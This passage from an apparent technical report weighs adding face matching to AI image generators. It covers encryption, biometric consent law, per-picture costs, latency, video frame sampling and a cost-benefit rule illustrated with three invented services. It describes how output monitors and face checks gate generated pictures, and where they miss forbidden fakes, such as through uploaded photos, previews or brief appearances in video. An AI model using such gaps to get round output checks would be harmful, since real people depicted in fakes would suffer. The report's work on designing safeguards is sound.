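Ordinary encryption protects a gallery on a stolen disk, but the system has to decrypt the embeddings before it can compare them. *Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity suits this method fairly well because it needs only multiplication and addition once every embedding has length 1. Comparing one face with 10,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about 5.1 million multiplications, which a computer does very quickly with ordinary numbers but much more slowly with encrypted ones. Some methods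 also introduce small errors, which could change the result for a face very close to the match threshold. The operator would have to measure the slowdown and the errors on its own system.

Operators still need consent if they encrypt biometric data or apply a secret transformation to it. BIPA covers information based on a biometric identifier "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", and an operator that holds the key can still identify people. Privacy improves more if a separate organisation holds the key and tells the generator only whether a face matches, though in Illinois disclosing biometric data to that organisation may also require consent.

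A smaller gallery of reference faces reduces the legal work. An operator could far more easily ask 300 election candidates for signed releases before a campaign than ask 10,000 actors, athletes and politicians. The smaller gallery would protect fewer people, but those who agreed could also supply good reference photographs.

The service can log that a picture matched a public figure without recording which one, and separately count how often each gallery entry matches. The counts would still show which entries cause too many false alarms, but not which users' pictures the service blocked. But the operator then couldn't spot a user who repeatedly tries to make fakes of the same minister. It could instead keep a record of which public figure each user's pictures matched for a few weeks, long enough for appeals and investigations, and then delete it.

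## Cost, delay and when face matching is worth adding

Searching a generated picture for known faces takes much less computation than generating it. The larger burdens of face matching are probably the staff needed to maintain the gallery, the legal work and the permitted pictures it wrongly blocks.

### The price of one picture

OpenAI charges developers by the token, a small unit of text or image data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Image generation* guide put one picture from GPT-Image-2.6, the company's newest generator, at 823 output tokens. At $30 per million output tokens, the picture costs about 2.5 cents, excluding charges for the prompt and any uploaded photograph.

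A prompt check costs far less than a face search. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list includes a small text model, gpt-6-luna, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists face searches in *Amazon Rekognition pricing* at 0.1 cents per picture, falling in steps to 0.04 cents for pictures beyond the first 35 million in a month.

For comparison, a general image monitor has to read each finished picture. According to a reply in *Pricing of nano banana?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google charges 0.11 cents for a model to read one image, though that may have changed.

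| Step | Price per picture | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | $0.00011 | gpt-6-luna reads 1,000 tokens of policy and prompt and writes 20 |
| Generation | $0.02469 | 823 output tokens |
| Face search | $0.0004 to $0.0010 | One search at AWS prices |
| General monitor | $0.0011 | Reading one picture at Google's price, without the model's answer |

A face search therefore adds between 1.6 and 4 per cent to the price of generation. These figures are based on retail prices, so a company that runs its own generator and face recogniser would probably pay less for both.

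Group pictures cost more because AWS charges for each operation. For a picture of ten people, detecting the faces and then searching for each one would take 11 operations, which would cost about 1.1 cents at the highest rate.

Only blocking a request at the prompt saves the cost of generating the picture. In the earlier either-flag example, the name filter stops 23,400 of a million requests, which saves about $578 at OpenAI's price. The face check then stops another 11,026 pictures, which the service has already spent about $272 generating.

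Face matching adds cost when a blocked user tries again and the service has to generate another picture. That $272 isn't part of the added cost, because the service would have generated the same pictures without face matching.

### Running the gallery and answering appeals

AWS would charge $50 to compute 50,000 face embeddings, enough for five photographs each of 10,000 people, and 50 cents a month to store them. *City Sentinel* (2026) describes a surveillance system that keeps its embeddings in memory and refreshes them every five seconds. An image service built the same way could start protecting a new minister seconds after adding her.

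Checking the photographs costs more. If an employee spends five minutes on each person, checking 10,000 people takes about 833 hours, or about $33,000 at $40 an hour. An operator could instead pay for AWS's ready-made celebrity recognition, which starts at the same price as a face search, but the operator would have less control over whom the system recognises.

Enrolling people in a gallery requires checking that each applicant is really in front of the camera. AWS charges 1.5 cents to examine a short selfie video for signs of a printed photograph, a mask or a deepfake, so 100,000 enrolments would cost $1,500. Checking identity documents would cost extra.

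Appeals are expensive because people have to review them. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour, spending 30 seconds on a picture costs 25 cents, about ten times the price of generating it. Clear error messages could prevent some appeals. OpenAI can tell a developer whether the input or the output was blocked and give a broad category, such as violence, but it doesn't reveal the scores. When an output is blocked, its sample code suggests that the user change the prompt and generate again, which means paying for another picture.

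### How long users wait

Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that the faster version of GPT-Image-2.6 can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. OpenAI says complex prompts can take up to two minutes. The service has to withhold the finished picture until the face check ends, so a slow check could annoy users even if it were cheap.

Computing the embedding takes very little time. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reports 3.76 milliseconds per face on an iPhone 15 Pro for one version of ArcFace, which *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) calls the de facto baseline among open face recognition models. That version uses about 6.3 billion operations per face, while comparing the result with 50,000 stored embeddings takes only 25.6 million multiplications. Finding and aligning the face adds time, but if the whole check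 took a tenth of a second, it would lengthen a six-second wait by less than 2 per cent.

Some published speeds understate delay. *FaceMoE* (2026), a paper on recognising low-resolution faces, reports 10.27 milliseconds per image on an RTX A5000, a workstation graphics card. But the researchers processed 800 images at a time, and each batch took about 8.1 seconds. A user whose picture was in such a batch could wait longer for the face check than for the picture to be generated. An operator should measure delay with one picture at a time, as *Towards Robust Classroom Attendance* (2026) did when it compared recognition models, reporting the median of 100 runs.

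The speed measured on large batches is still useful for estimating how much hardware a service needs. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, or about 6,600 a second, according to company figures reported by Mediasat. At the speed reported in *FaceMoE*, about 68 of those graphics cards could compute one embedding for every image. Face detection, group pictures and busy periods would require more. Searching the same images through AWS would cost about $1.6 million a week at its lowest published rate, so a company of that size would have a strong reason to run its own recogniser.

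A general monitor can take much longer than a face search. In Singh and colleagues' tests, Gemini took a median of 7.2 seconds to analyse an image, longer than the fastest version of GPT-Image-2.6 takes to generate one. A service that already waits for a monitor can run the face search at the same time, which should add no delay.

Partial previews are a harder problem. OpenAI lets developers show up to three unfinished versions of a picture while it is being generated, for an extra 0.3 cents each. If a preview shows Marta Keller, the invented minister, taking a bribe, it is too late to block the finished picture, because the user has seen the preview and may have saved it.

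Searching every preview would mean up to four searches per picture instead of one, and a rough preview may not match the gallery even when a person would recognise the minister. It is safer to blur faces in previews, or to show no previews when the user has uploaded a photograph of a person. Checking previews does let the service stop drawing when one matches strongly, which saves the rest of the computation.

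OpenAI's animated GIFs have no previews, but each has 2 to 16 frames, nine by default. Searching one face per frame in a nine-frame GIF would cost 0.9 cents at AWS's highest rate.

### Checking video

Sora could make clips of up to 20 seconds when OpenAI published its system card in December 2024. The output classifiers for child safety scanned two frames a second, or 40 frames for the longest clip. The check for deceptive election content scanned one frame a second, or 20 frames for the same clip.

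OpenAI didn't describe a face search for these clips. If an operator searched two frames a second, with one face in each frame, a 20-second clip would cost 4 cents to search at AWS's highest rate for images and 1.6 cents at its lowest. The search could miss a face that appeared for less than half a second.

Checking more frames also raises the chance of a false match. If 1 per cent of innocent frames matched somebody and the errors were independent, 33 per cent of innocent 40-frame clips would contain at least one match. The real share would be much lower, because most frames in a clip show the same few faces. The operator could require several matching frames before blocking a clip, but it would then miss a politician who appeared only briefly.

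OpenAI ran some of Sora's checks while the video was still being generated. This approach works well for the prompt and uploaded photographs, which the service has from the start, but less well for the faces in the generated video. Sora was a diffusion model, which starts with a video that looks like static and removes the noise from many frames together, so the service couldn't check a finished first second while the model worked on the rest.

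### A rule for deciding

An operator should add face matching when the harm it prevents is worth more than everything it costs:

*A* × *H* > *F* × *L* + *N* × *c* + *B*

For one month:

- *A* is the number of additional forbidden pictures that face matching stops.
- *H* is the average harm, in dollars, that stopping one of them prevents.
- *F* is the number of additional false blocks.
- *L* is the average loss from one false block, including the user's irritation, another generation and any appeal.
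- *N* is the number of pictures the service checks.
- *c* is the cost of computation for each check.
- *B* is the cost of maintaining the gallery and complying with biometric law, including the expected cost of lawsuits.

*A* includes only pictures that the existing checks would have let through. If a face matcher recognises the minister in 10,000 forbidden pictures, but the name filter and the monitor already stop 9,900 of them, *A* is 100. Likewise, *F* excludes permitted pictures that another check would have blocked.

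To estimate *A*, the operator can multiply the number of forbidden pictures that existing checks miss by the share of those pictures that show somebody in the gallery, and then by the share of those faces that the matcher catches.

*H* is the hardest value to justify. A fake photograph of a candidate on the night before an election may do enormous damage, while most forbidden pictures may never be shared. An operator that can't settle on a value can divide the total cost by *A* and decide whether stopping one more picture is worth that much.

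### Three services

Suppose three services each make 10 million pictures a month. Searching every picture once costs each service $7,200 a month at AWS's prices. Face matching wrongly blocks one picture in 1,000, or about 10,000 a month, and each false block costs 50 cents: 2.5 cents for another generation, 2.5 cents for appeals (if one blocked user in ten appeals) and 45 cents for the user's time and irritation. The matcher catches 80 per cent of people in the gallery. These error rates and the values for harm and compliance are invented.

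| Service | Additional forbidden pictures stopped | Harm prevented | Total cost | Add face matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only generator | 8 | $800 | $32,200 | No |
| Photorealistic generator with uploads | 2,000 | $200,000 | $112,200 | Yes |
| Service that permits satire | 20 | $10,000 | $32,200 | No |

Face matching is not worth adding to a text-only generator that draws few recognisable people. The existing checks miss ten pictures a month of public figures in the gallery, and face matching stops eight of them. At $100 of harm each, that prevents $800 of harm. The gallery and legal compliance cost $20,000, but even if they were free, false blocks and computation would still cost $12,200.

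Face matching becomes worth adding if a new version of the generator draws famous people so well that the existing checks miss a little over 400 such pictures a month, or about one picture in 25,000. It would also be worth adding with the original ten missed pictures a month if the average harm per picture were above about $4,000, which an operator might believe during an election.

In a photorealistic generator that accepts reference images, the existing checks miss 5,000 forbidden pictures a month because an uploaded photograph can supply a face that the prompt doesn't name. Half of these pictures show people in the gallery. Face matching stops 2,000 of these 2,500, which prevents $200,000 of harm. The gallery and compliance cost $100,000 because uploads also contain the faces of private people, whose consent the service may need.

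This result depends on whom users depict, because face matching costs more than it is worth if the gallery covers less than about 28 per cent of the missed pictures. Only 6 per cent of the Grok pictures in Bouchaud's sample showed a public figure. At that rate, face matching would stop 240 pictures and prevent $24,000 of harm. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, a gallery of the 50 most common celebrities would have covered about 17 per cent of the material, which is too little. A gallery of all 2,700 celebrities would have covered 44 per cent, which is enough if the larger gallery doesn't raise the legal costs.

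A lawsuit could also reverse the conclusion about whether face matching is worth adding. With the original coverage, it stops being worthwhile if the gallery and compliance cost more than about $188,000 a month.

Because the search is so cheap, checking every picture is better here than checking only those made from uploads. If pictures made from uploads are a tenth of all pictures but four-fifths of the forbidden ones that face matching would stop, checking only those would save about $10,700 on computation and false blocks. It would also let through another 400 forbidden pictures, which would cause $40,000 of harm.

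If a service permits satire but bans sexual depictions, a face match alone is no reason to block a picture, because the picture may be a permitted joke about the minister. If users made 100,000 permitted jokes a month about people in the gallery, blocking every match would stop 80,000 of them, a loss of $40,000.

The service could instead apply a stricter test for sexual content when a face matches. Its monitor already checks every picture for such content but misses 1,000 sexual pictures a month, 200 of which show people in the gallery. The stricter test stops 20 of those 200, which prevents $10,000 of harm at $500 each. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 10,000 permitted pictures, such as a cartoon of the minister in a swimming costume. The total cost, including $20,000 for the gallery and compliance, is again $32,200.

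Face matching becomes worth adding if the service allows sexual pictures of invented adults. A monitor that doesn't recognise an actress will let through a sexual fake of her because it looks like a permitted picture. If this happens 1,000 times a month with people in the gallery, face matching stops 800 of the pictures and prevents $400,000 of harm. Stopping 65 a month would be enough to cover the same costs. But face matching would still not protect people outside the gallery, such as a user's former partner, so banning all sexual pictures is simpler and safer.

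### When a general monitor is already in place

A service that already has a general monitor has less to gain from face matching. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the prompt check and the monitor together missed 27 of 685 forbidden pictures, so an additional check could have stopped at most those 27.

If a quarter of the 27 pictures showed people in a face gallery, and face matching caught 80 per cent of those, face matching would have stopped about five pictures, compared with the 129 that only the monitor caught. Under the same assumptions, it would have stopped about 12 pictures in thinking mode, where the monitor added 184.

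This comparison may underestimate face matching, because the test wasn't specifically about real people. OpenAI also warned that its test prompts don't represent ordinary use, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how many forbidden pictures its own users make.

To estimate how many forbidden pictures face matching would catch, an operator could run a face search on 100,000 randomly chosen pictures that passed the existing checks, without blocking any, and have people review the matches. The searches would cost $100. If the reviewers confirmed 20 forbidden pictures, the estimate would be 2,000 in 10 million, the number assumed for the photorealistic generator. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere between about 1,200 and 3,100, but even the low end is above the 1,122 needed to cover the costs in that example.

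If the reviewers found none, the true figure would probably be below 300 in 10 million. That would be just enough to rule out face matching for the text-only generator, where it would need to stop 322 to be worth adding. Even a trial involves computing face embeddings, so the operator would have to deal with biometric law before starting.

### Users who can make the picture elsewhere

Neither check applies to someone who runs an open image model on their own computer, so *H* is lower if blocked users then make the picture at home. In the photorealistic generator example, face matching stops being worthwhile if more than about 44 per cent of the people it blocks do this, assuming their pictures cause as much harm as the blocked ones would have.

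The share probably depends on how determined the users are. A person who has already installed an open model to make sexual fakes can easily go back to it. Someone on X who asks Grok to alter a stranger's photo in a reply may not bother to install anything, so a block may prevent the picture altogether.
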